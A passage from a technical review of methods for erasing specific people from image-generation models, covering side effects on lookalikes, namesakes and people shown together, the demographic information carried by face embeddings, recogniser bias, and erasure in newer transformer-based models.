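Strangely, the table shows Concept Ablation, UCE and MACE drawing random celebrities more recognisably than the unedited model. Erasing Rihanna shouldn't make Tom Hanks ten points more recognisable. Wei and colleagues don't explain the improvement, but they mention that the methods generate pictures with different software. UCE has its own sampling loop, and Concept Ablation uses custom attention code and more denoising steps. The unedited model took 2.5 seconds per celebrity picture, while UCE took 16. These software differences could easily affect how often a detector recognises a face.

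Li and colleagues noticed something similar with ANT, whose edited model had a better FID on everyday scenes than the original. They suggest that the extra training made the model's general concepts more consistent. This is a guess that might be true of everyday scenes, but it concerns picture quality, not faces. In the 100-celebrity test, by contrast, MACE made retained people less recognisable. So the safest comparison in EMMA is between random and similar people under the same method, because the same edited model and software produced both sets of pictures.

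ChatGPT chose the celebrities counted as similar, and nobody checked the choices with a face recogniser. They may well reflect profession, fame and era as well as looks. This could even be the more useful test for a model prompted by name, because the damage spreads through text vectors. But it doesn't show what happens to a woman who looks very much like an erased actress and has nothing else in common with her.

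Other benchmarks add little about people. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), which introduced EraseBench, found that erasing a concept often degrades similar ones. But Wei and colleagues' survey of benchmarks lists no celebrities in EraseBench, none in SEE (2025), which is built on 79 everyday objects, and only ten in HUB (2025). *SELECT* (2025) reports that side effects are concentrated among the concepts closest in meaning to the target, and that some concepts are much more sensitive than others to the choice of replacement. The same is presumably true of people, and EMMA's figures are consistent with this.

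### Damage by distance in a face GAN

A face GAN allows a more direct test, because a developer can pick faces at any chosen distance from the target. In an appendix to *SUGAR*, Nguyen and colleagues sampled latent codes 35 to 65 units from an erased person's code, then compared the original generator's pictures with those from the generators that GUIDE and SUGAR had edited.

At 35 and 40 units, the faces changed visibly and looked more like the replacements. The changes became smaller with distance, until the edited generators' pictures almost matched the originals. SUGAR deliberately protects faces only at about 30 units, so it still visibly damages some faces farther away.

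This is the clearest illustration of how side effects fade with distance, but Nguyen and colleagues give no identity scores for the different distances, and the sampled faces don't belong to real people. Nothing links 35 units to a value of identity similarity either, so we can't tell whether a typical target has a few real people within that range or thousands.

The amount of damage also depends on who is erased. In ten runs, each erasing one person with SUGAR, the average similarity between retained people's identities before and after the edit ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. With GUIDE, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. The order of least damaging removals also differed between the two methods. The fifth person was the least damaging to remove with SUGAR but the fourth least damaging with GUIDE. A developer probably can't predict the side effects from the target's face alone, and would have to measure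 them after each request.

### Removing only what the target doesn't share

CARE, which Upman, Jain and Gowda introduced in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (July 2026), is meant to avoid the damage by removing a better-chosen direction. They observe that a celebrity's vector contains information about human faces in general as well as information that identifies the person, so deleting the entire vector deletes both.

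They built CARE on AdaVD, the method in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024). Both methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates a picture, so anyone with the model's files can switch them off. They change the values in the cross-attention layers, which carry the visual content that a prompt contributes. If x is a value vector from the user's prompt and d is the direction to remove, the new value is

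x′ = x − δ · [(d · x) / (d · d)] · d

The fraction measures how much of d is present in x, and the formula subtracts that much. The gate δ is near zero unless the prompt's value resembles the target's. AdaVD simply sets d to t, the target's own value vector. CARE first records the value vectors of a few retained concepts, normally six, as the rows of a matrix B, and calculates

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

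where M is the number of retained concepts. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the retained concepts have in common with it. With a very large γ, this has no effect and CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d becomes the part of t at right angles to all the retained vectors, and anything built purely from those vectors passes through unchanged. This is the same geometry as full protection in the worked example.

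Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, Marilyn Monroe and Melania Trump, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used FID to measure how much each erasure changed the pictures of other celebrities, and a lower score means less change. Each cell gives the AdaVD score first, then the CARE score.

| Person erased | Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
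| Bruce Lee | erased | 6.68 → 3.29 | 5.08 → 4.37 | 6.39 → 5.07 | 13.11 → 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 7.88 → 5.92 | erased | 4.46 → 4.36 | 5.43 → 5.01 | 9.33 → 4.53 |
| Melania Trump | 7.32 → 6.33 | 6.86 → 4.06 | erased | 6.52 → 6.85 | 5.74 → 4.38 |

CARE preserved the others better in 11 of 12 cases. It also erased the targets more thoroughly, judging by CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text prompt. For Bruce Lee, the score was 30.77 before any edit, 20.67 with AdaVD and 18.42 with CARE.

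The exception is Anne Hathaway when Melania Trump is erased. Upman and colleagues attribute it to the two women being hard to separate, but it may just be noise. They took AdaVD's scores in this table from the AdaVD paper. When they ran both methods themselves in a smaller trial, Hathaway's score improved from 6.93 to 5.09.

Removing Bruce Lee harmed images of Tom Cruise the most, even though their faces are easy to tell apart. If the AdaVD figure is reliable, two people can be close inside the model without looking alike, and a developer who protected only Lee's lookalikes would have missed Cruise.

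These scores don't show that retained people stay recognisable, because FID can also rise when the pose, lighting or background changes. MACE's FIDs on the same test are between 68 and 79, more than five times AdaVD's worst, yet in EMMA the detector recognised about 90% of the retained celebrities under MACE. With CARE, a user who asks for Anne Hathaway gets nearly the same pictures as before. This is a stricter standard than keeping her recognisable and an encouraging sign, but her recognisability hasn't been confirmed with a face recogniser. All five people are also famous, and none was selected for resembling another.

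The smaller trial supports the worked example on one point. When Upman and colleagues replaced the usual retained concepts with ones closely related to Bruce Lee, the erasure was weaker (his CLIP score rose from 17.19 to 22.88) because the method had protected some of his own features. Less predictably, Tom Cruise's pictures also changed more (an FID of 9.98 instead of 6.53). Protecting the people most like the target can therefore weaken the erasure and also change other people more, at least when the list has only six concepts.

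Erasure can change abruptly with γ, which Upman and colleagues present as a gradual control over the balance between erasing and preserving. With γ at 0.10, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 30.01, meaning CARE had hardly erased him. At 0.20 it was 17.19, and raising γ to 1.0 made little further difference. Melania Trump's score also fell sharply between 0.10 and 0.20, from 29.39 to 21.59. A developer would need to check that each target has been erased, since a slightly low setting produces excellent preservation scores but almost no erasure.

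CARE is fast enough to make that practical, since it needs 1.2 seconds of preparation and adds 0.7% to the time it takes to generate each picture. It is unknown whether it can erase many people at once, because the trials with several targets used only cartoon characters. In those trials, Mickey Mouse was harder to erase when Snoopy was erased too.

### People who share a name

There is little evidence on namesakes. Lu and colleagues show a picture in which Bill Murray's likeness survives after MACE erases 100 celebrities, including Bill Clinton. Li and colleagues do the same for John Lennon after erasing John Wayne with ANT. Both papers call these cases difficult because the two people share a first name, but neither gives a separate score for namesakes.

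MACE offers some indirect evidence about namesakes. It focuses on the later, less noisy stages of generation, which was meant to spare other people called Bill, and this greatly improved the recognition of retained people. Lu and colleagues say that it helps most when the erased names overlap with others, and makes only a small difference otherwise. But their scores cover all 100 retained celebrities, most of whom presumably don't share a name with a target, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from namesakes.

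Shared first names are a problem because Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder calculates each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. The vector for "Bill" is therefore identical in "a photo of Bill Clinton" and "a photo of Bill Murray". This corresponds to a similarity of 1 in the worked example, where fully protecting one man leaves the other unchanged. An edit has to distinguish them through the vectors for the surname, any words after it, and the padding.

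A shared surname should be easier to handle, because the vector for "Clinton" already reflects whether "Bill" or "Hillary" came before it. This is an inference from the encoder's design, and a benchmark could easily test it by erasing one member of a famous family and scoring the others.

Two people with the same full name are much harder to separate. "Chris Evans" is both an American actor and a British broadcaster, and the name alone gives the model the same vectors for both, so an edit that works only through the name can't erase one and keep the other. Given just the name, the model will draw whichever man appeared most in its training captions. Only extra words, such as "the radio presenter", could separate them.

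Shared names are a problem for private people too. If a schoolteacher has the same name as a film star, erasing that name removes the film star and does nothing for the teacher, because the model was already drawing the film star. A request based on the teacher's photo avoids this confusion, since a photo-based generator identifies people by their faces, but it puts her lookalikes at risk instead of her namesakes.

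### Two people in one picture

In the cases so far, the retained person appears alone. Users also ask for two people together, which puts the erased name in the same prompt as the name that should still work. The text encoder mixes the whole prompt into the later vectors, so an edit that responds to the erased name can also affect the other person, even if their names and faces have nothing in common.

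*Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) proposes a method called GLoCE for this case. It adds a small module to the model, made of low-rank matrices and a gate, and calculates the module's settings from a few generated pictures without any training. The gate works on locations in the picture, and the paper's activation maps show it opening where the target's figure is forming and staying closed elsewhere. The matrices can therefore change one person without changing the person next to them.

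NLCE, which Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) present in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adds protection for similar concepts. It works in three stages:

- It weakens the target's directions in the key and value matrices, and puts back the part that they share with neighbouring concepts. It finds these neighbours by searching a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, for similar text vectors, then dropping obscure or abstract results and ranking the rest by visual similarity.
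- It runs the model once to see which parts of the picture still attend to traces of the target, then runs it again with less attention to those traces in those places.
- Where the traces remain strong, it sets the picture's internal features to zero.

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues tested both methods on prompts of the form "an image of [target] and [retained]", following a test from the GLoCE paper. The table shows how often a celebrity detector still recognised the retained person. SLD, a 2023 method, steers image generation away from concepts described in forbidden text without changing the model's weights.

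| Method | Anna Kendrick erased | Elon Musk erased | Bill Clinton erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, other layers (ESD-u) | 22.67% | 39.33% | 14.67% |
| ESD, cross-attention only (ESD-x) | 61.33% | 57.33% | 46.00% |
| UCE | 58.00% | 56.67% | 58.67% |
| MACE | 78.00% | 70.67% | 65.33% |
| AdaVD | 72.67% | 84.00% | 82.00% |
| SLD | 93.33% | 92.00% | 94.67% |
| GLoCE | 94.67% | 95.33% | 95.33% |
| NLCE | 94.00% | 93.33% | 96.67% |

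With GLoCE and NLCE, the detector recognised the erased person in at most 1.33% of pictures and the companion in at least 93%. The general-purpose methods did far worse. In EMMA, the detector recognised about 87% of random celebrities after UCE had erased someone else. When the erased person was in the same prompt, it recognised fewer than 60%. The two tests used different people and settings, so the gap is only a rough guide, but its size suggests that testing with portraits of one person at a time misses much of the damage.

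GLoCE and NLCE are effectively tied. All the scores are multiples of two-thirds of a percentage point, so there were probably 150 pictures per target, and the two methods would then differ by only one to three pictures. In a separate comparison of how much the rest of the picture changed, NLCE did better for two of the three targets.

The evidence that NLCE protects similar concepts comes from tests on flowers and dogs. When NLCE erased one dog breed, it preserved the other breeds better than GLoCE did. The celebrity test checks the person standing beside the target, who need not look like the target, so it doesn't measure whether lookalikes are protected.

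SLD's good result is a reason to be cautious about the test. SLD erases poorly elsewhere. In the results that Li and colleagues list, the detector still recognised the celebrities in 87% of SLD's pictures when there were 100 to suppress. Yet here the target was recognisable in at most 3.33%. Erasing one person is easier than erasing 100, but the prompt may also lower the figure because it asks for two people. Image models often have trouble drawing two specific people together, and a picture that shows only the companion, or shows the companion twice, would count as a success for both erasing and retaining. The celebrity results don't include the unedited model, so they don't show how often both people appeared before any erasing.

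## Can a person's identity be separated from sex, age and ethnicity?

Suppose a developer erases a 60-year-old Korean actress from an image model. Ideally, the model would respond to requests for her by generating a different Korean woman of about 60, and would still generate other Korean women as well as before. This is possible in principle because many people share the same sex, age and ethnicity, so a face can change identity while keeping all three. But a representation that identifies a person also reveals that person's sex and ethnicity, so a method that tries to edit only the "identity part" of a face will probably change those traits too.

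### What a face embedding gives away

A face recogniser's embeddings contain information about sex and ethnicity, even though it isn't trained to predict them, because these traits help to tell people apart. Researchers measure how much information about a trait the embeddings contain by training a second program to predict the trait from them, then testing it on people who were not in its training data. The traits are coarse dataset labels, usually two sexes and a handful of ethnic groups.

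*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tried four kinds of predictor on ArcFace embeddings and reported the most successful. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attached a small prediction network to an ArcFace model and trained the combined model, which may have changed the ArcFace part too. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for 113 traits, including beards and earrings.

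| Study and test photos | Sex | Ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öztürk and colleagues, IJB-C and RFW | 96.0% | 90.0% (four groups) | not measured |
| Guo and colleagues, FairFace | 94.3% | 71.3% (seven groups) | 60.3% (correct age band) |
| Terhörst and colleagues, CelebA | 98.4% | no labels | 83.6% (young or not) |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for sex, 25% for four ethnic groups and about 14% for seven. The age estimates in *FaceLinkGen* were off by 4.4 years on average.

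Terhörst and colleagues got much weaker results from ArcFace on a smaller set of photos, where their program distinguished Black people from everyone else with only 63% accuracy. Its accuracy was 95% with embeddings of the same photos from FaceNet, an older recogniser. They think ArcFace stores such traits in more complicated patterns, which take more examples to learn. So failing to read a trait from an embedding is weak evidence that the trait is absent.

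### What it costs to remove a trait

Öztürk and colleagues explain why nobody can completely remove a trait from an embedding that still identifies the person. Let R be the embedding, Y the person and C the person's sex. If R determines Y, it also determines C, because C is a fact about Y, so the remaining uncertainty about C, written H(C | R), is zero. If R contained nothing about sex, that uncertainty would equal H(C), the uncertainty for a person picked at random, which is above zero in any mixed population. In practice, an attacker could use the embedding to find a labelled photo of the same person and read their sex from the label.

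Hiding a trait from someone who has no such photo is more feasible. TEMPER compresses each embedding into fewer numbers, and is trained so that a classifier can't predict the trait from them. ArcFace normally matches 97.6% of genuine pairs at a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a thousand. TEMPER still matched 82.4% when sex could be predicted little better than by guessing (at most 52.5%), and 79.6% when the same was true of ethnicity (at most 27.5%). The ethnicity result is less secure, because predictors trained on photos more like the test photos recovered some information about ethnicity from every version. But a recogniser can evidently tell most people apart with little information about their sex, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to change a face's identity without changing its sex.

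Subtracting directions from a face embedding isn't enough to remove a trait, though. A method called LEACE removes the directions that a linear classifier could use to predict the trait. It cut a linear classifier's accuracy on sex from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a small neural network still scored 96.0%, about the same as before. Several erasure methods also subtract directions, but mostly from text vectors rather than face embeddings, so this result suggests they might fail without proving it. A developer who subtracts "the female direction" before looking for someone's identity may leave most of the information about sex in place.

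Erasure only needs the easier kind of separation, where the identity changes and the traits stay. But methods score better on the usual measure if they change the traits as well. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) notes that recognisers give higher similarity scores to pairs of people of the same sex and race. So, all else being equal, replacing the Korean actress with a Norwegian man lowers identity similarity more than replacing her with another Korean woman, which makes the method look more thorough.

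*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) found that two photos of the same person had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.49, while photos of two random people averaged 0.08. PIU, the method for photo-based generators that maps each target to another celebrity's identity, erased best when the celebrity's similarity to the target was 0.1. That is about the similarity between two random people, who could easily differ in sex or ethnicity, which may explain why PIU's own examples include changes in both. The comparison is loose because PIU averages several photos of each person.

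### IREU: finding identity by swapping faces

IREU, which Shi and colleagues presented in June 2026, is designed to edit only identity. It is for portrait generators that take a photo and a text prompt, and it retrains only the photo encoder. This encoder is CLIP, a general-purpose model rather than a face recogniser, so its embedding also includes information about clothes and background.

The method needs one photo x of the target and has four steps:

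1. A face-swap program puts a randomly chosen person's face onto the target's photo, keeping the rest of the scene.
2. The original encoder computes embeddings of the real photo, z, and the swapped one, z_f. Their difference is Δz = z − z_f.
3. The program ranks the positions in the embedding by the size of the difference. The top 40% form a mask M, which is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere.
4. Training pushes the encoder's output for the target's photo towards a new point, z̃ = z + α(M ⊙ Δz), with α = 100.

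The full loss, where ε is the original encoder, ε_u the edited one and x₊ a photo of a retained person, is

L = 0.1 · ‖ε_u(x) − z̃‖ + ‖ε_u(x₊) − ε(x₊)‖

Δz points from the swapped face towards the target's own, so adding it moves the embedding away from the swap partner, a hundred times as far as the swap moved it. The replacement is therefore whatever the generator draws from the embedding that training ends up with. It isn't the swap partner, and nobody chooses it.

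Shi and colleagues tested IREU on FastComposer, a portrait generator built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared it with a simple baseline that pushes the target's whole embedding away from its old position, and with their own reconstruction of BIA, the method that absorbs neighbouring identities. They also showed 54 people 12 pairs of pictures, each with one generated before erasure and one after, and asked whether both pictures were of the same person.

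| People erased | Method | Similarity to the target's photo | Similarity to other photos of the target | Judged the same person | Retained people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BIA | 0.05 | 0.18 | 27.9% | 0.82 |
| 1 | Whole embedding | 0.03 | 0.16 | 8.3% | 0.51 |
| 1 | IREU | 0.01 | 0.15 | 7.0% | 0.85 |
| 5 | BIA | 0.15 | 0.32 | 59.0% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Whole embedding | 0.02 | 0.19 | 11.8% | 0.20 |
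| 5 | IREU | 0.02 | 0.15 | 12.5% | 0.78 |

IREU erases about as well as the simple baseline and spares other people far better, especially with five targets. The edited encoder also worked without further training in PhotoMaker, another portrait generator, where the similarity between pictures made before and after erasure was 0.14 for erased people and 0.84 for retained people. The human judgements agree with the recogniser. However, the study doesn't report how often the judges would have called two strangers the same person, so it's hard to tell how close 7% is to the minimum.

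The mask may not be the only reason other people are left intact. The baseline pushes the embedding as far as it can with no set target, while IREU moves it toward a fixed point, and that difference alone could spare other people. There is some separate evidence that the mask helps, since pictures of retained people got worse as the edited share of the embedding grew, particularly above 40%.

### What the mask picks out

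The swap partner is random, so in a collection with similar numbers of men and women, about half of all swaps pair people of different sexes. Many also cross ethnic groups or decades of age. An embedding position that responds to women in general, rather than to this particular woman, will then show a large difference and enter the mask. Because the swap keeps the target's hair and clothes, the mask should miss some cues to sex, but it should still include those in the face.

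Shi and colleagues checked whether the mask depends on the partner. They made masks for one target with ten different partners and found that any two masks shared 70% of their positions on average, where chance would give 40%. They reasonably conclude that the selected positions are stable, but a stable mask could still contain a lot of information about sex, age and ethnicity. It might not even be specific to faces. If some positions in a CLIP embedding vary more than others from one picture to the next, they will rank highly whatever the program compares.

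One simple control would be to swap only between people of the same sex, similar age and same ethnicity, and see how much the mask changes. Another would be to compare two ordinary photos of the same person and see how many of the same positions appear. A more direct test would be to run a classifier on the pictures after erasure and count how often the replacement keeps the target's sex, age and ethnicity. The reported results include none of these tests, and the scores for retained people are averaged over everyone. IREU is therefore good evidence that editing part of an embedding does less damage than editing all of it, but not that the edited part represents identity.

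### Does erasing a celebrity change how the model draws everyone else?

EMMA, the benchmark that also tested lookalikes, includes a score for bias. Wei and colleagues gave each model sets of matching prompts, such as "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a man" or "a woman". For ethnicity they used "a White person", "a Black person" and "an Asian person". The score for a group a is

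B_a = average of [sim(I_n, I_ref) − sim(I_n, I_a)]

where I_n is the picture from the neutral prompt, I_a is the one for the group, and I_ref is the one for men or for White people. A positive score means that "a person" looks more like the reference group. The main results measure similarity with CLIP, which compares content, and the supplement repeats them with SSIM, which compares the structure of the images. Each cell gives the CLIP score for models after celebrity erasure, with SSIM in brackets.

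| Model | Women | Black people | Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 0.005 (0.051) | 0.031 (0.051) | 0.021 (0.026) |
| Concept Ablation | 0.006 (0.015) | 0.039 (0.054) | 0.028 (0.022) |
| ESD | 0.012 (0.047) | 0.024 (0.037) | 0.017 (0.005) |
| UCE | 0.002 (0.046) | 0.031 (0.038) | 0.018 (0.023) |
| MACE | 0.010 (0.057) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.020 (0.022) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unedited | 0.009 (0.034) | 0.052 (0.105) | 0.067 (0.126) |
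| Forget-Me-Not | 0.001 (−0.005) | 0.035 (0.006) | 0.042 (0.004) |

Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but their CLIP scores support this only for gender. ESD's gender score more than doubled, while its scores for Black and Asian people fell. When ESD erases objects, art styles, logos or unsafe content, the gender score also rises, the score for Black people falls, and the score for Asian people falls or stays the same. The SSIM results in the supplement don't support the ethnicity claim either, because all three of ESD's celebrity scores fell. Unless the paper uses a criterion it doesn't state, the claim about ethnicity is probably a mistake.

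Even the rise in gender bias is doubtful. It is a change of 0.007 in a difference between similarities that mostly lie between 0.7 and 0.95. Each model's gender score comes from 15 prompt sets with ten pictures per prompt, or 150 comparisons. The supplement prints 12 individual comparisons, and in those the difference ranges from −0.22 to +0.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If that is typical, the average of 150 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.008, which is larger than the change itself. (The printed examples illustrate visible differences, so they may exaggerate the spread.)

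Wei and colleagues argue that small averages can hide large differences in single cases. For the prompt about two people riding an elephant, the gender difference went from −0.11 in the original model to +0.09 after ESD erased "cat". But random variation would produce cases like that too. Wei and colleagues also suggest that methods with more training steps shift bias more, but Forget-Me-Not used only 35 steps and changed the ethnicity scores the most.

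A lower bias score can also result from damage to the model. If the model stops responding properly to "man" and "woman", its neutral pictures will resemble both about equally and the score will approach zero. Forget-Me-Not appears to be the only method that consistently reduces bias, but it also made the celebrities it was meant to keep much less recognisable.

The score is based on pictures of anonymous people under umbrellas, so it doesn't show whether erasing Denzel Washington harms the model's pictures of other Black actors more than its pictures of White ones. EMMA's 50 celebrities have labels for sex and ethnicity, so breaking down the recognition scores by those labels would be an easy first step.

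### Replacements with a default sex and ethnicity

In EMMA, UCE maps an erased name to "celebrity" and MACE maps it to "person". Wei and colleagues observe that neutral prompts consistently produce pictures closer to those from prompts for men than for women, and closest to those from prompts for White people. Their scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 show a tiny lean towards men and a clearer one towards White people. So if a user asks for an erased Black actress, a model that treats her name as "person" may well draw someone White.

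Using an average face as the reference point causes a similar problem. GUIDE, the early method for face GANs, replaces the target with a face on the opposite side of the average. The average reflects whoever was common in the training photos, so a person from an ethnic group that was rare in them differs from it partly because of her ethnicity. GUIDE reverses that difference along with the rest, so her replacement should look even less like a member of her group than the average face does.

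The closest measurements come from face anonymisers, which replace the face in a photo with an invented one. They aren't erasure methods, but they also have to supply a plausible other person. *FairDeFace* (2025) ran an automatic classifier on the results of three GAN-based anonymisers. The new face kept the original person's race only about half the time, but kept their age more than 80% of the time. The anonymisers kept race least often for Black men and women and most often for White women. Some of this may be the classifier's own error.

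SUGAR's learned replacements, which often keep the target's skin colour, are better in this respect.

### Recognisers that make more mistakes for some groups

Most erasure scores come from face recognisers, whose error rates differ between groups. Öztürk and colleagues set a single ArcFace threshold that wrongly matched one in a thousand pairs of strangers overall. They then expressed each group's false-match rate relative to the geometric mean of the groups' rates.

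| Group | Relative false-match rate |
|---|---|
| Women | 1.35 |
| Men | 0.74 |
| Asian | 1.69 |
| African | 1.42 |
| Indian | 1.27 |
| Caucasian | 0.33 |

By these figures, ArcFace wrongly matches women 1.8 times as often as men, and Asian people five times as often as Caucasian people. Other recognisers will have different rates, but an erasure test with a single cut-off is likely to inherit some similar imbalance.

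When the developer erases an Asian woman and the model draws a different Asian woman, the recogniser is more likely to identify her as the target. The developer may then strengthen the edit unnecessarily and damage other people's pictures. The same error also hides damage to retained people. If an Asian woman's pictures have drifted towards a stranger's face, the recogniser is more likely to accept them as hers.

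A developer could reduce both problems by comparing each score with the scores of strangers from the same group, instead of using one threshold for everyone. The developer could also remove the trait from the embeddings before scoring. Removing most of the information about ethnicity cut the Asian rate from five times the Caucasian rate to 1.6 times, but the recogniser then missed about 5% of genuine matches instead of 2.3%. Such a recogniser should also give a lower erasure score to a method that erases people by changing their ethnicity.

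### Erasing many people from one small group

The mass-erasure experiments described earlier don't test what would happen if 20 journalists from a small ethnic minority all asked for erasure, because they average their scores over a mixed group of celebrities.

The one-target calculation for lookalikes extends to this case. Suppose any two members of the group have vectors with similarity s, and the developer erases n of them with the same kind of least-squares edit and the same penalty λ, without protecting anyone by name. Every retained member of the group then moves by this fraction of the average shift from the targets to their replacements:

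ns / (1 − s + ns + λ)

With λ = 0.1, this gives:

| People erased | Retained member moves, s = 0.2 | Retained member moves, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 45% |
| 5 | 53% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 94% |

Two people with a similarity of 0.2 don't look much alike, and erasing one barely affects the other. But erasing 20 people from a group with this level of similarity moves everyone else in the group most of the way to being erased, because the 20 edits add up along whatever the group has in common. Real methods protect a list of retained names, which would reduce the effect for group members on the list, but a small minority may have few members famous enough to be included.

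The choice of replacement matters a great deal because the fraction applies to the *average* shift. If all 20 journalists become "person", the average shift points out of the group and takes the other members along. If each journalist gets a different replacement from within the group, the individual shifts point in different directions and largely cancel, so the average shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of people erased. This is a geometric argument, not an experimental result, and diffusion models are far from linear. As a simple test, one could erase 20 people from one group, erase 20 from a mixed crowd, and compare how recognisable the remaining members of the group are in each case.

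## Does erasure work in newer image models and in video?

Most of the evidence on erasing people by name comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, from 2022. Researchers still use these models, presumably because it makes new results easy to compare with old ones. As recently as October, *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and erased only one person, Taylor Swift. Newer image models have a different design, and some of the usual edits make them produce only noise. Researchers have found methods that avoid this and have also erased celebrities from several video models, but the tests are small and some of the scores are hard to interpret.

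### What changed after Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 removes noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it. The prompt enters only through the cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3, Flux and most other recent models use a diffusion transformer instead. The transformer cuts the latent into small patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a long stack of similar attention blocks.

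The words of the prompt also become tokens and go through the same stack. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux are dual-stream models, in which text and image tokens attend to each other but have separate weight matrices. Flux merges the two streams partway through. A single-stream model such as Z-Image joins text and image tokens into one sequence and processes both with the same matrices.

Text encoders have also grown. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux add T5, a much larger language model that encodes each word using the words on both sides of it. The vector for "Bill" therefore depends on whether "Clinton" or "Murray" comes next, which should make people who share a first name easier to separate. But a larger encoder can probably also match more descriptions to a person, which gives users more ways to request someone without typing the name.

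### Why the old edits fail

UCE and MACE change key and value matrices that process only text. In a single-stream model, the same matrices also process the picture. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, show the problem by writing the sequence as image tokens stacked on text tokens, H = [H_img ; H_txt]. The keys are then

K = H W = [H_img W ; H_txt W]

and the queries and values have the same form. Suppose an edit adds ΔW to W so that "Barack Obama" produces somebody else's keys. The edit also adds H_img ΔW to the keys of every patch in the picture. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned these matrices directly, the images collapsed, even if they changed only one layer.

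UCE is also harder to apply to transformers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, so UCE can solve for the new weights in one step. In a transformer, the text tokens change from block to block as they mix with the image tokens, so a name has no fixed vector to use in that calculation.

Another option is to block all attention to the target's name without changing the weights. Jiang and colleagues found that this removes a concept easily, but that a misspelling brings it back. For example, typing "Eiffle" produced the Eiffel Tower.

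### Z-Erase

Z-Erase, published in March 2026, solves the collapse by training small adapters that act only on text tokens:

H′_img = H_img W

H′_txt = H_txt (W + ΔW)

The model still processes image tokens with its original weights, so it can still generate images. But a developer can't merge the adapter into W, because the merged matrix would also affect the image tokens. Anyone with the model's files can therefore remove the adapter, as with GRACE's adapters.

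The erasing loss is ESD's, with its strength η set to 2. A second term reduces the attention that other tokens pay to the target's name, and a preservation loss compares the edited model with the original on other concepts. The total is L_erase + λ · L_preserve, and λ adjusts itself after each training step:

λ_new = λ − β · [(L_preserve,before − L_preserve,after) / α + ε]

α is the learning rate, β controls how quickly λ changes, and ε is the tolerance for damage. If the preservation loss rises by more than αε in one step, the bracket is negative and λ increases, so the next step protects other concepts more. Otherwise λ falls, and the next step restricts erasure less. In demonstrations with Leonardo DiCaprio and Taylor Swift, a very small ε left the faces almost unchanged, while a large one distorted the pictures.

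For the main celebrity test, Jiang and colleagues used Z-Image Turbo, a fast version of Z-Image with six billion parameters. They chose 50 names to erase, replacing each with "a person", and 50 to retain. They excluded people the model couldn't draw well and added fictional characters, so a dozen of the retained names are characters such as Batman, Doraemon and the Hulk. The other methods in the table also had their edits restricted to text tokens, because unrestricted edits would have ruined the model.

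| Method | Erased group (lower is better) | Retained group (higher is better) | Difference | FID on everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Z-Image Turbo | 33.91 | 32.24 | −1.67 | 26.33 |
| ESD, cross-attention version | 27.66 | 27.20 | −0.46 | 33.15 |
| UCE | 21.91 | 25.70 | 3.79 | 52.28 |
| MACE | 24.06 | 28.52 | 4.46 | 30.79 |
| EraseAnything | 23.25 | 27.36 | 4.11 | 27.86 |
| Z-Erase | 23.52 | 28.34 | 4.82 | 27.83 |

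(The paper prints 3.71 as the difference for EraseAnything, but its own scores give 4.11.)

The group scores look more like CLIP's raw similarity scores than the CLIP classification accuracy that Jiang and colleagues describe. Raw scores are often in the 20s and low 30s even when a picture matches its caption. If the figures were accuracies, the unedited model would produce a recognisable celebrity only a third of the time, even though Jiang and colleagues had excluded the people it draws badly. The object results would be even stranger, because the unedited model scores 24.7 on a list that includes pizza, cats and cars. If the figures are similarity scores, the table shows that the similarity between pictures and names fell by about ten points for erased people and about four for retained people, but not how many people are still recognisable.

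Z-Erase has the best balance between the two groups, but MACE is only 0.36 behind and scores slightly higher on retained people. Picture quality differs more. UCE doubles the FID, while Z-Erase barely changes it. EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux, does almost as well as Z-Erase once its edits apply only to text tokens, so this restriction probably matters more than the self-adjusting λ.

We also can't learn much from the test about how erasure would work for a company with many requests to remove people. Jiang and colleagues say their main experiments erase one concept at a time. To erase several, they average the adapters, so with 50 people each adapter would have 2% of its normal strength. Averaging also made MACE's adapters interfere with each other. Jiang and colleagues tried Z-Erase on HunyuanImage-3.0, another single-stream model, but there they tried to erase nudity, objects,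 styles and abstract ideas, not people.

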